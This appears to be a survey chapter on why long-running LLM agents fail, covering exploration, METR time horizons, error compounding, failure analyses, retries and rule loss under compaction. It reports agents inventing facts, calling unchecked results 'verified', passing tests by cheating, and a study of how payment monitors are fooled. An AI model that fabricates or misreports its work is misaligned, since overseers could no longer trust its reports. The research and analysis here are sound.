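### Agents that rotate their strategies

In *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026) tested fallback in a simulation with agents that are not language models. Each simulated day, an agent has to find food on a 15-by-15 grid, seeing only the cells next to it. Barriers fill 30% of the grid, and a tenth of them move overnight.

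One strategy at a time controls the agent's movements. The agent switches to the next strategy on its list when the current one has no legal move or runs out of time, and after the last it returns to the first. Each strategy starts the day with an allowance of five steps, which doubles every time its turn comes round. All the strategies receive every observation, including those made while another strategy is in control. A strategy that plans from a map can therefore account for barriers the agent discovered during an aimless search.

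| Strategies | Average steps to food |
|---|---|
| Random walk that avoids turning back | 536 |
| Least-visited cell next | 250 |
| Follow the smell of food, then random walk | 200 |
| Follow the smell, then least-visited cell | 99 |
| Plan from remembered map, then least-visited cell | 80 |
| Shortest route with full knowledge | 15.5 |

An agent that only follows the smell gets stuck in dead ends, and one that only plans from memory fails on the first day, when it doesn't know where the food is. Each strategy needs a second one that works where it fails. An agent that combined smell, map and least-visited cells averaged 56 steps. These figures don't separate the benefit of sharing observations from the benefit of simply having a second strategy.

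The timing of the switch also mattered. With a fixed limit of five steps per turn, the agent that alternated between smell and random walking never finished the trials, because it left each dead end only briefly before the smell led it back. It averaged 127 steps with a limit of 20 and 229 with a limit of 80. With the doubling allowance it averaged 200, which is worse than with a well-chosen limit but better than with a bad one, and doubling doesn't require knowing beforehand how far away the food is. For the agent with the map, doubling gave 80 steps, compared with 83 to 118 for the fixed limits.

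The booking agent could use the same schedule by giving each strategy ten tool calls, then twenty, then forty. This keeps one slow website from using up the budget before the agent has written to anyone.

### Committing too early

Madani's agents switch because a program makes them, but an LLM agent that decides for itself may settle on an early favourite. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents pass each arithmetic question to one of two partners. One partner answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%, but the agents saw only the partners' records so far. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5, with 50 questions per run and 30 runs for each model.

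All three models tended to give almost all the questions to one partner, which was the better one in many runs and the worse one in many others. They usually chose that partner within the first few questions and kept to the choice.

The researchers compared them with the Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus to options with few trials. In its standard form, it picks the option $a$ with the highest value of

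$$\hat{p}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\hat{p}_a$ is the option's success rate so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $t$ is the number of trials in total. Suppose one partner has answered six of nine questions correctly and the other has failed its only question. The first scores $0.67 + 0.71 = 1.38$ and the second scores $0 + 2.15 = 2.15$, so the rule gives the second another chance. In the experiment, UCB mostly chose the better partner but continued to try the other.

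No method could reliably identify the better partner in 50 questions. Even if an agent gives each partner 25 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which is more than the true gap of 10. Always choosing the worse partner would also produce only five fewer correct answers, on average, than always choosing the better one. The models' mistake was to commit to one partner after a handful of questions, when the records gave almost no evidence of which was better.

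A second test gives stronger evidence. Ten agents running Qwen2.5-7B received different passages of text, only some of which helped answer the question. The useful partner changed from one question to the next, so relying on a favourite made no sense. Agents told to balance trying new partners against using proven ones did worse than agents that chose at random. A formula similar to UCB, given the same information, did much better.

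In a third test, with four different models, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. Qwen may have been the best partner available, since the other two were also small models. But GPT-5 hardly tried them, so it had little evidence for its choice.

These results suggest that the harness should handle exploration when an agent makes the same kind of choice many times. An office that books rooms every week could have a program record how often each strategy works and apply a rule such as UCB. A single booking involves too few attempts for such a rule to help much.

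### Changing the tool but not the approach

Some agents respond to failure but change too little. Park, Baek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond One Path* with ten text-based puzzles, each with several solutions that work in different ways. In one, the agent has to deal with a beehive and can put on protective clothing and remove the nest, calm the bees with smoke, phone an expert, or lure the swarm to a tree. Each agent had four attempts per puzzle, and the researchers blocked any solution it had already used.

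Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of eight models, found 53.6% of the solutions, GPT-5.4 found 48.2%, and the weakest models found 12.5%. People found 79.9% on average. When one approach failed, the models often tried a different tool in the same way, such as replacing one liquid with another to drive off the bees. Park and colleagues call this "mechanism shift failure". In the booking task, this would mean writing to a twelfth hotel in a town where eleven are full.

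Part of the gap may come from the test's harness, which showed the models only the last ten steps. The average number of steps was between 25 and 36, so a model could repeat an approach because its earlier failures were no longer in its input. Persisting with one approach also hurts more on these puzzles than on most tasks, because the researchers designed them so that the obvious approach fails.

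In their remedy, the harness groups failures by the object the agent was working on, whatever tool it used. When the failures for one object pass a threshold, the harness hides the goal and the past failures so that they don't narrow the model's ideas too soon. The model then suggests two to four actions while seeing only its surroundings, its tools and the actions available. The harness shows the goal and failures again, and the model picks one of its suggestions. All four models tested found more solutions this way. An earlier method that encouraged wider exploration also helped, but the agents took many more steps and their actions became less original.

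For the booking agent, this would mean counting refusals from "hotels in town" together instead of treating each hotel as a new case. After five refusals, it might list everything it could do with an email account and a payment card, then check the list against the manager's limits.

Another experiment suggests that some models also stop looking once they find something that works. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and then guessed its recipe. A surprise test at the end covered all six potions.

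People chose the same potion as on the previous turn 54% of the time. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B did so more often. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B brewed successfully more often than people during the game but scored lower on the test, because they had kept making potions they already knew. Claude did badly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored much as people did and scored nearly perfectly on the test. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, switched potions more often than people but performed poorly.

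The players chose their own goals, and nobody had asked them to learn every recipe, so repeating a known one was reasonable. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how models pursue an assigned goal. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and its test score dropped somewhat less when the researchers asked it to reason step by step. Still, an agent with the same habit might book one familiar hotel every week and have no alternative ready when that hotel is full.

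### Running a company for 500 days

The tests so far isolate one kind of choice, but *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) required agents to combine many. Each agent ran a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with no customers and one million dollars. It set prices, bought advertising, paid for product development and negotiated with business customers, using 34 tools and a database of 19 tables. It could not see how satisfied customers were or how much they would pay. Competitors improved, tastes changed, and spending on research could take weeks to pay off. The score was the cash left at the end, and a negative balance ended the run.

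The researchers ran 16 models three times each and compared them with a simple program that used no language model. The program kept prices fixed, concentrated advertising and development on a few groups of customers, and adjusted computing capacity to recent demand.

| Agent | Best final cash, in million dollars | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 15.76 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12.63 | 1 of 3 |
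| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.31 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.40 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.37 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.07 | 1 of 3 |

No model beat the rule, and only three finished any run with more cash than they started with. Four others went bankrupt in every run. In June, The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported, from an earlier version of the results, that Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had beaten the rule, with Fable 5 at 47.15 million dollars. The current version lists Fable 5 at 12.63 million dollars and GPT-5.5 at about 33,000 dollars, with the rule's result unchanged.

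The comparison favours the rule in one respect, because the researchers tried a range of settings for it and reported the best, whereas each agent had to learn about the market while running the company. The result shows that a simple strategy can do well in this market, but a person might not have found that strategy in a single attempt.

The researchers link success to exploring a wider range of strategies. In each model's best run, Fable 5 kept changing its plans until late in the simulation, Opus 4.8 explored early and then became passive, and Opus 4.7 soon fell back on cutting costs and waiting. But this compares only three runs, and the fixed rule beat them all while barely changing anything. The researchers had already explored on its behalf when they searched for good settings. The results therefore fit early exploration followed by commitment at least as well as constant change.

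Focusing development money on improvements for particular groups of customers also seems to have helped. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money this way, Opus 4.8 spent 51%, and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt within 59 days in every run, spent 11%. The fixed rule also concentrated its spending.

Even when the simulation lasted only 50 days, no model finished above its starting cash, so the length of the task can't be the only problem. The harness also made a large difference. Compared with the researchers' minimal harness, Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex. Both models took fewer actions per simulated day in those products, possibly because the products' instructions are written for software development.

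Some newer models have beaten a fixed rule in a similar game. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) placed eight companies in one market for 500 days and let each agent revise its decisions once a week. Each agent's score was its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus the company's starting value, averaged over 24 results. GPT-6 Astra gained about $117,000, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. The fixed rule lost $47,000, and the other five models lost more. Qwen's gain is uncertain because its average changed sign when the researchers repeated some runs.

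This is a different market with a different rule, so the result doesn't overturn the one from *CEO-Bench*. The records suggest how the successful agents handled changes of strategy. Qwen wrote down in advance when it would reverse a change to a price or budget. Sol spent heavily on marketing and capacity, then cut back as demand weakened. Astra regularly trimmed unused stock and capacity. Yan and colleagues offer these as possible explanations for the agents' success but did not test them separately.

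Their method is also useful when sub-agents divide up work. They replaced one agent with the fixed rule, let the other seven companies adapt, and compared results for that company and the whole market. Sol's company did about 132,000 dollars better than the rule in the same position, but the eight companies together did 90,000 dollars worse on average. With Astra, both figures improved. The companies were rivals, so Sol had no reason to improve the total. But when sub-agents share a goal, the total is what counts, and one that looks productive by itself may be using up a budget or a supply of rooms that the others need.

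### When to persist and when to switch

One failure is weak evidence against a strategy, because a strategy that works 80% of the time still fails one time in five. Switching strategies, like replanning, can leave work half-finished, and the new strategy may need information the agent hasn't gathered yet. But if repeated failures have a common cause, each further attempt wastes effort.

Suppose a hotel offers a suitable room with probability 0.3 in an ordinary week and 0.02 during a trade fair, and the agent considers the two equally likely. After $n$ refusals, the chance that it is an ordinary week is

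$$\frac{0.7^n}{0.7^n + 0.98^n}$$

This falls from 34% after two refusals to 16% after five. One refusal doesn't justify a change, but after five the agent should probably try another town or check whether there is a trade fair, which might take a single search.

A strategy remains worth trying while its chance of success times the value of the goal is greater than its remaining cost, and no alternative offers more. Money already spent doesn't count. If writing to venues costs 8 and works 80% of the time, it is worth trying when a booking is worth more than 10. If the chance drops to 48% after two failures, the booking has to be worth more than about 17.

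The agent should switch strategies when it repeats an action and gets the same error, when different tools fail on the same target, or when an assumption behind the strategy turns out to be false. Another sign that it should switch is that recent steps have produced no progress or new information. It should also switch while it has enough budget left to try the alternatives. If it has 200 tool calls and reserves 80 for writing to venues, it can use at most 120 on the other two strategies.

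An agent needs more patience when a strategy's results are delayed. A company that has just paid for research will have less cash for weeks, whether or not the research succeeds, and a venue that takes a day to answer may still offer a room. Before starting such a strategy, the agent can decide when to judge it and what result would make it stop. For the booking, it might write to ten venues on Monday and try the next town if none has offered a room by Tuesday afternoon.

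## Why long tasks fail, and how errors are found and repaired

An agent with a clear goal, a sound plan and several strategies can still fail because of one small mistake. The booking agent may misread a price, write to the wrong address or enter 13 March instead of 12 March. Each mistake may be unlikely, but a long run gives the agent many chances to make one.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task takes $N$ steps, all of which have to be right, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that the whole run succeeds is

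$$p^N$$

At 99% per step, a run of 10 steps succeeds 90% of the time and a run of 100 steps only 37% of the time. Half of all runs have failed by about step 69. More generally, the success rate falls to $s$ after

$$N_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests of single steps can hide progress. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on such a test, but it moves the halfway point from 69 steps to 693.

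This model treats every error as final, whereas an agent may notice the wrong date and correct it before paying. If it repairs a share $\rho$ of its errors before they do harm, the chance of success becomes

$$\left[1 - (1-p)(1-\rho)\right]^N$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and repairs four in five of its errors completes 100-step tasks 82% of the time, and its success rate doesn't fall to 50% until tasks reach about 346 steps. An agent that makes a fifth as many errors and repairs none does equally well.

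### METR's time horizon

The number of steps an agent takes is a poor measure of how demanding a task is, because an agent that keeps failing and retrying can turn a job of 20 operations into one of 80. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

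METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate where it has no reliable timing. The agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating, which raise scoring problems of their own. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

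$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human needs for the task, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 4 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours, because METR's tasks come mostly from software work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the times were also new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would often have been faster.

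*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. It found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. That fits the repair formula, in which correcting errors extends a run as much as avoiding them does.

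METR estimates a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so too few difficult tasks remained to show where its ability ends. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Below 16 hours, the estimates are steadier. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, most results fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

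In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published another update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

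In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic, citing METR's own list of how they differ from real work, which includes the absence of other agents and the small number of "punishing" tasks. An agent will have a longer horizon on tasks where it can try something, see it fail and fix it than on tasks where its first mistake can't be undone, such as a non-refundable booking. METR also reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adds that in OpenAI's data on its own research work, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. These objections are strong reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of office work, but weaker reasons not to compare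 two models on the same tasks.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford tested the simple model on METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the activity of a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. Whatever the agent, the model predicts the same ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons:

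$$\frac{h_{80}}{h_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. It was 27 minutes, only 0.09 times the 50% horizon. For an agent that could do half of the tasks lasting nearly five hours, it failed surprisingly often on short ones.

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with one more parameter, $k$:

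$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

If $k$ is 1, the failure rate is constant. If $k$ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimate of $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model, with most values near 0.6. For the people who did the tasks, it was about 0.37. The formula gives these results:

| | $k$ | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon | Success on tasks four times the 50% horizon |
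|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 1 | 0.32 | 6% |
| Typical agent | 0.6 | 0.15 | 20% |
| People | 0.37 | 0.05 | 31% |

Among the models Hamilton analysed, newer ones had longer horizons but about the same $k$, so they improved at all task lengths without their $k$ moving closer to the human value. Opus 4.5 may be an exception, because its two horizons correspond to a $k$ of about 0.48, between the usual value for agents and the value for people. However, Hamilton's direct estimate of its $k$ was close to those for other agents. Ord calls this puzzling and suspects noise in the data. The ratio between Opus 4.6's two horizons is even harder to interpret, because the upper end of the interval for its 50% horizon is 13 times the lower end.

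A ratio well below 0.32 is evidence that a single constant failure rate doesn't fit an agent's results across all of METR's tasks. It doesn't prove that the agent becomes more reliable during a run, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

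Differences of this kind can produce a low ratio by themselves. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours on the half of the tasks that suit it and 30 minutes on the other half. If the failure rate is constant within each half, the ratio in each is 0.32. Across all the tasks, however, the 80% horizon is 21 minutes and the 50% horizon is 111 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. The overall failure rate seems to fall with length only because nearly all the long tasks that the agent completes come from the half that suits it.

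The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while outside this range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small change in an agent's success rate can also change its 80% horizon a lot, and Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is near the edge of that range.

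The choice of curve matters most where users need high reliability. If the 50% horizon is five hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a $k$ of 0.6 gives 16 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody yet knows the 99% horizon, although much useful work requires 99% reliability.

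### When one error leads to another

Success rates for whole tasks can't show how errors within a run affect each other, so Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model's input contains a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best model in this comparison, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

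Accuracy on each turn also fell as the runs went on. The cause could have been the longer input or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models were still almost perfect. The more errors the researchers inserted, the more new errors the models made, and larger models were no less affected. Because the researchers chose the errors, the effect can't be due to some runs being harder from the start.

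Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The booking agent can't avoid the effect this way, because it has to use the prices and dates it recorded earlier.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the pattern in other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimated that an agent's earlier mistakes contributed to about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of research questions), 33% on WebShop, and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). They identified these cases by hand, and deciding which steps count as mistakes is partly a matter of opinion.

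Most leading models now reason before they act, so the effect that Sinha and colleagues isolated may matter less than it did in 2025. But more recent evidence also suggests that errors cluster. Wang and colleagues cite *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which compared repeated runs of the same model on the same task. After a tool call that departed from the usual successful route, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. They also cite an older result for GPT-4. Its attempts to edit code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The GPT-4 result is weaker evidence, because difficult edits are more likely to fail both the first time and later.

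Errors can also build up until a run breaks down suddenly. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Each decision is simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. Every model tested had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot orders or got stuck in a loop, and never recovered. These breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up, so running out of context is unlikely to be the main cause.

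Newer models still perform very unevenly on this kind of task. In *CEO-Bench*, the simulated software company, GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with more than 11 million dollars and went bankrupt in the other two. This is only indirect evidence that the problem persists, because a bankruptcy can result from a poor strategy as well as a breakdown.

Wang and colleagues model errors of this kind by treating a run as clean, contaminated by an error that the agent can still repair, or permanently failed. In their example, which uses invented numbers, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. About 10% of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps if the agent never repairs anything, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance per step of repairing a contaminated run. The example illustrates how much depends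 on finding an error while the agent can still repair it.

### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

Wang and colleagues' study, from November 2026, examined how often agents find their errors in time. For each of 95 failed runs, a separate instance of Claude read the whole record, looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure, and noted any evidence that had contradicted that fault. Eighty-eight of the runs came from *Who&When*, a public collection of failures by teams of agents answering research questions. The other seven came from a collection that also covers programming.

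In the *Who&When* runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, and a further 67% of the run passed before the failure became visible.

| How the fault began | Runs |
|---|---|
| A wrong choice despite adequate information | 40 |
| An invented fact, result or check | 25 |
| A misread or ignored observation | 10 |
| A faulty handover between agents | 8 |
| A problem with a tool's interface | 7 |
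| A defective brief | 4 |
| A fault in an outside system | 1 |

Some inventions were placeholders. One agent passed the text "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success. Misread observations took longer to discover than inventions, with a median of 8.5 steps compared with 5.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven of these. In 41, they had the evidence in their input and never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent assigned to check results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

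An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Some response, usually a retry or a new plan, followed in 34 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. For example, if the booking agent wrongly believes that a hotel's price includes tax, choosing a different room there doesn't correct the mistake.

The study shows that many failing agents already had the information they needed, though the decisive evidence is easier to recognise after the failure than among hundreds of other lines during the run. The figures don't measure how often agents repair their errors in general, because all 95 runs failed and the study excludes those in which an agent found its mistake, corrected it and succeeded. Some of the failed runs included successful repairs of other errors.

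Claude also judged which safeguards could have detected the fault and reached the affected part of the system. Several safeguards could apply to the same run.

| Safeguard | Runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 |
| A task contract fixed at the start | 64 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 |
| A rule for ending runs that have stalled | 38 |
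| A record of the source of every stored fact | 36 |
| Human review | 31 |
| Tests of the result | 20 |

Recording sources would have been the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more than any other safeguard, mostly because it would have exposed claims the agents had made up. The booking agent, for example, could not have stored "price includes tax" without linking it to a particular email. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the plan, the brief or the stopping rule was at fault, so the restored agent would have gone wrong again.

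The run from section two in which an agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" shows why restoring the agent may not be enough. This run comes from a different collection than the 95. The agent was logged in as an administrator, so the chat system let it change the name. Only two of its 98 actions over 22 minutes changed anything outside the agent: it renamed the account and messaged the wrong person. It twice received observations that showed what had gone wrong but did not act on them. Restoring its memory would have ended its false belief that it had asked Alex, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

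No person has checked a sample of Claude's annotations. The best available comparison is with the human annotations of the decisive mistake in each *Who&When* run. Claude placed the first fault within one step of the step people had marked in 59% of runs, and before it in 37 of the 88. An earlier answer doesn't necessarily conflict with the human one, because people were marking the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which can come after the first fault. The estimates for the safeguards are less certain because nobody tested them.

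A text search, which didn't depend on Claude's judgment, found that a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 *Who&When* runs from one system. In 25 of these, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled the runs blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of those 25 failures. A developer who relied on the labels might have tried to improve the web-browsing agent when the harness was at fault.

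### Self-correction with and without outside checks

The simplest way to find an error is to have the agent check its own work, but this often fails because the agent relies on the same information and assumptions as before. Chen and colleagues conclude from the research that self-correction without outside evidence does not reliably improve reasoning, and Wang and colleagues note that it can make answers worse.

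In their running-total task, Sinha and colleagues told models to check the previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before each new addition. The Gemma3 models did better in the early turns, but the checks filled their context windows sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, because they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Removing older turns from the input helped more. That works for a running total, where only the latest value matters, but the booking agent would lose earlier quotes.

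Outside checks give an agent information it did not produce itself. A coding agent can run a test, and the booking agent can open the hotel's email again instead of rereading its own summary. Wang and colleagues describe CRITIC, a method in which a model revises its answers using results from tools. Other methods have the model answer separate questions about its draft, which can help even without a tool if the model answers each question independently of the draft.

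Such checks work best when the error is obvious. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately made tools fail. Agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. The booking agent is therefore more likely to react to "page not found" than to a price of £1,850 that should be £2,220. *CUA-Recovery* (2026) starts agents in one of 2,250 desktop states that already contain an error. The best result for recognising the error was 44%.

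A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the events that each check misses an error, both miss it with probability

$$P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)$$

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of errors. If the checks are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. But if both rely on the same outdated web page, the second might miss 80% of the errors that got past the first, and 16% would get through. Using a different model for the second check doesn't solve this, because both models would still rely on the same page. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments, which found that all the reliable ways to fool the monitors involved a shared source of evidence. A rule that counted independent sources was as safe as the best rule that counted the monitors' votes, but it blocked 0.9% of correct payments rather than 7.4%.

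After finding an error, an agent also has to correct everything that depends on it. If the hotel's price turns out to exclude tax, the agent has to change the stored price, the comparison with other hotels and any message it has drafted to the manager, but the emails asking for other quotes can stay as they are. REVISE, a system from 2026, records which results depend on which and redoes only the work that a correction affects. Without such a record, an agent either repeats too much work or leaves part of the error in place.

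Intervening can also do harm. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) found that the same intervention rescued some runs and disrupted others that were going well. Success improved when a separate component decided when to intervene.

### Retrying, restoring and undoing

Suppose the booking agent sends a £300 deposit and the connection fails before the hotel's system replies. The payment may have failed, or only the confirmation may have been lost. Trying again is harmless if the payment failed, but sends another £300 if it went through.

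Agents often repeat an action they have already requested. In *UndoBench* (2026), retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In a related test called LIMBO, leading models repeated an action that was still in progress, or whose request had arrived twice, in 56% to 74% of episodes. A standard remedy in ordinary software is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Adding a key to every such action reduced the rate of duplicates in LIMBO from 28% to 4%.

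The harness has to create the key before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry. Unlike a conventional program, a language model writes each request anew and may change the wording or a detail. A key calculated from the text of the request would then be different, and the hotel's system would treat the second payment as a new one. If the hotel doesn't support such keys, the agent should check its records for the payment, or ask the hotel, before paying again.

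Restoring an earlier state works well for things that the harness controls, such as files in a test environment. It removes a false belief from the agent's input, along with everything the agent based on it. But it can also erase the record of what the agent has already done, so if the harness returns the booking agent to a point before it paid, the agent may pay again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a security study of five agent frameworks, demonstrated such double payments. A harness can prevent them by keeping a log of outside actions that survives the restoration. It can also give the restored agent a note on what went wrong, so that the agent is less likely to repeat its mistake. The system AgentRewind does this with information from the earlier attempt.

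Once an action has affected someone else's system, the agent can only try to compensate with another action, such as cancelling the booking or asking for a refund. Database researchers described this approach in 1987 for long transactions, which they called sagas. Each part of a saga has a matching action that offsets it, and if a later part fails, the system carries out the matching actions for the parts already done. The booking agent can easily and reliably offset a provisional hold by releasing the room. Getting a refundable deposit back takes a few days and may fail, and no action can offset an email with the attendees' home addresses.

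An agent can sometimes avoid the need to compensate by delaying its outside actions. Cordon, a system from 2026, collects these actions in an outbox and releases them only after checking them together. The booking agent could prepare ten enquiries this way, and a check before release would catch the wrong date in all of them. But the agent can't leave a deposit in the outbox for long if another customer wants the same room.

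## Keeping to the goal over a long run

An agent that repairs its mistakes can still fail if it stops pursuing the user's goal partway through. The booking agent may send sixty emails over two working days, and throughout that time it has to keep looking for a room for 40 people and stay within the manager's limits.

### How a goal lasts from one call to the next

The model retains nothing between calls, because its parameters stay fixed during a run and each output depends only on the text that the harness sends. The manager's instruction can therefore affect the fortieth step only if the fortieth input contains it or something based on it.

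| Where the goal is | What the model receives | How the goal can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in context | The original wording, in every call | The harness cuts the oldest text when the input grows too long |
| Notes | What the agent wrote down earlier, such as a to-do list | The agent leaves out a limit or records it wrongly |
| Summary | A shortened version of the run so far | The summary omits a rule that no recent step involved |
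| External store | Passages that the harness retrieves from a file or database | The search doesn't return the rule when the agent needs it |

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, call memory "just another form of context". A rule stored in a database has no effect until the harness copies it into the model's input.

Suppose the manager has added "do not pay a deposit" to the instruction. After forty emails the input is nearly full, so the harness has a model replace the older messages with a summary:

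> Find a room for 40 people on 12 March for at most £2,000. Six of the ten venues contacted are full. The hotel by the station offers a room for £1,850 and will hold it until 5 p.m. Two venues have yet to reply.

Every line is correct, and the agent can use it to continue its search. The deposit rule is missing because no venue had mentioned a deposit yet. An hour later the hotel asks for £300 to extend the hold, and the agent pays. The agent still has its goal, the payment serves that goal, and nothing in its input forbids paying. If the manager had asked the agent what it was doing before it paid, the answer would have sounded right.

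### Rules lost when the history is compressed

Developers call this kind of shortening compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often it leads agents to break rules. Each test session begins with a message that states a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of ordinary work, the agent receives a request that would normally lead it to break the rule. A program checks whether the agent's tool call breaks the rule, for example by including an outside address.

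Five of the nine rules were arbitrary company policies. The other four were safety norms that models often follow without instruction, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Seven models attempted each task three times under each condition.

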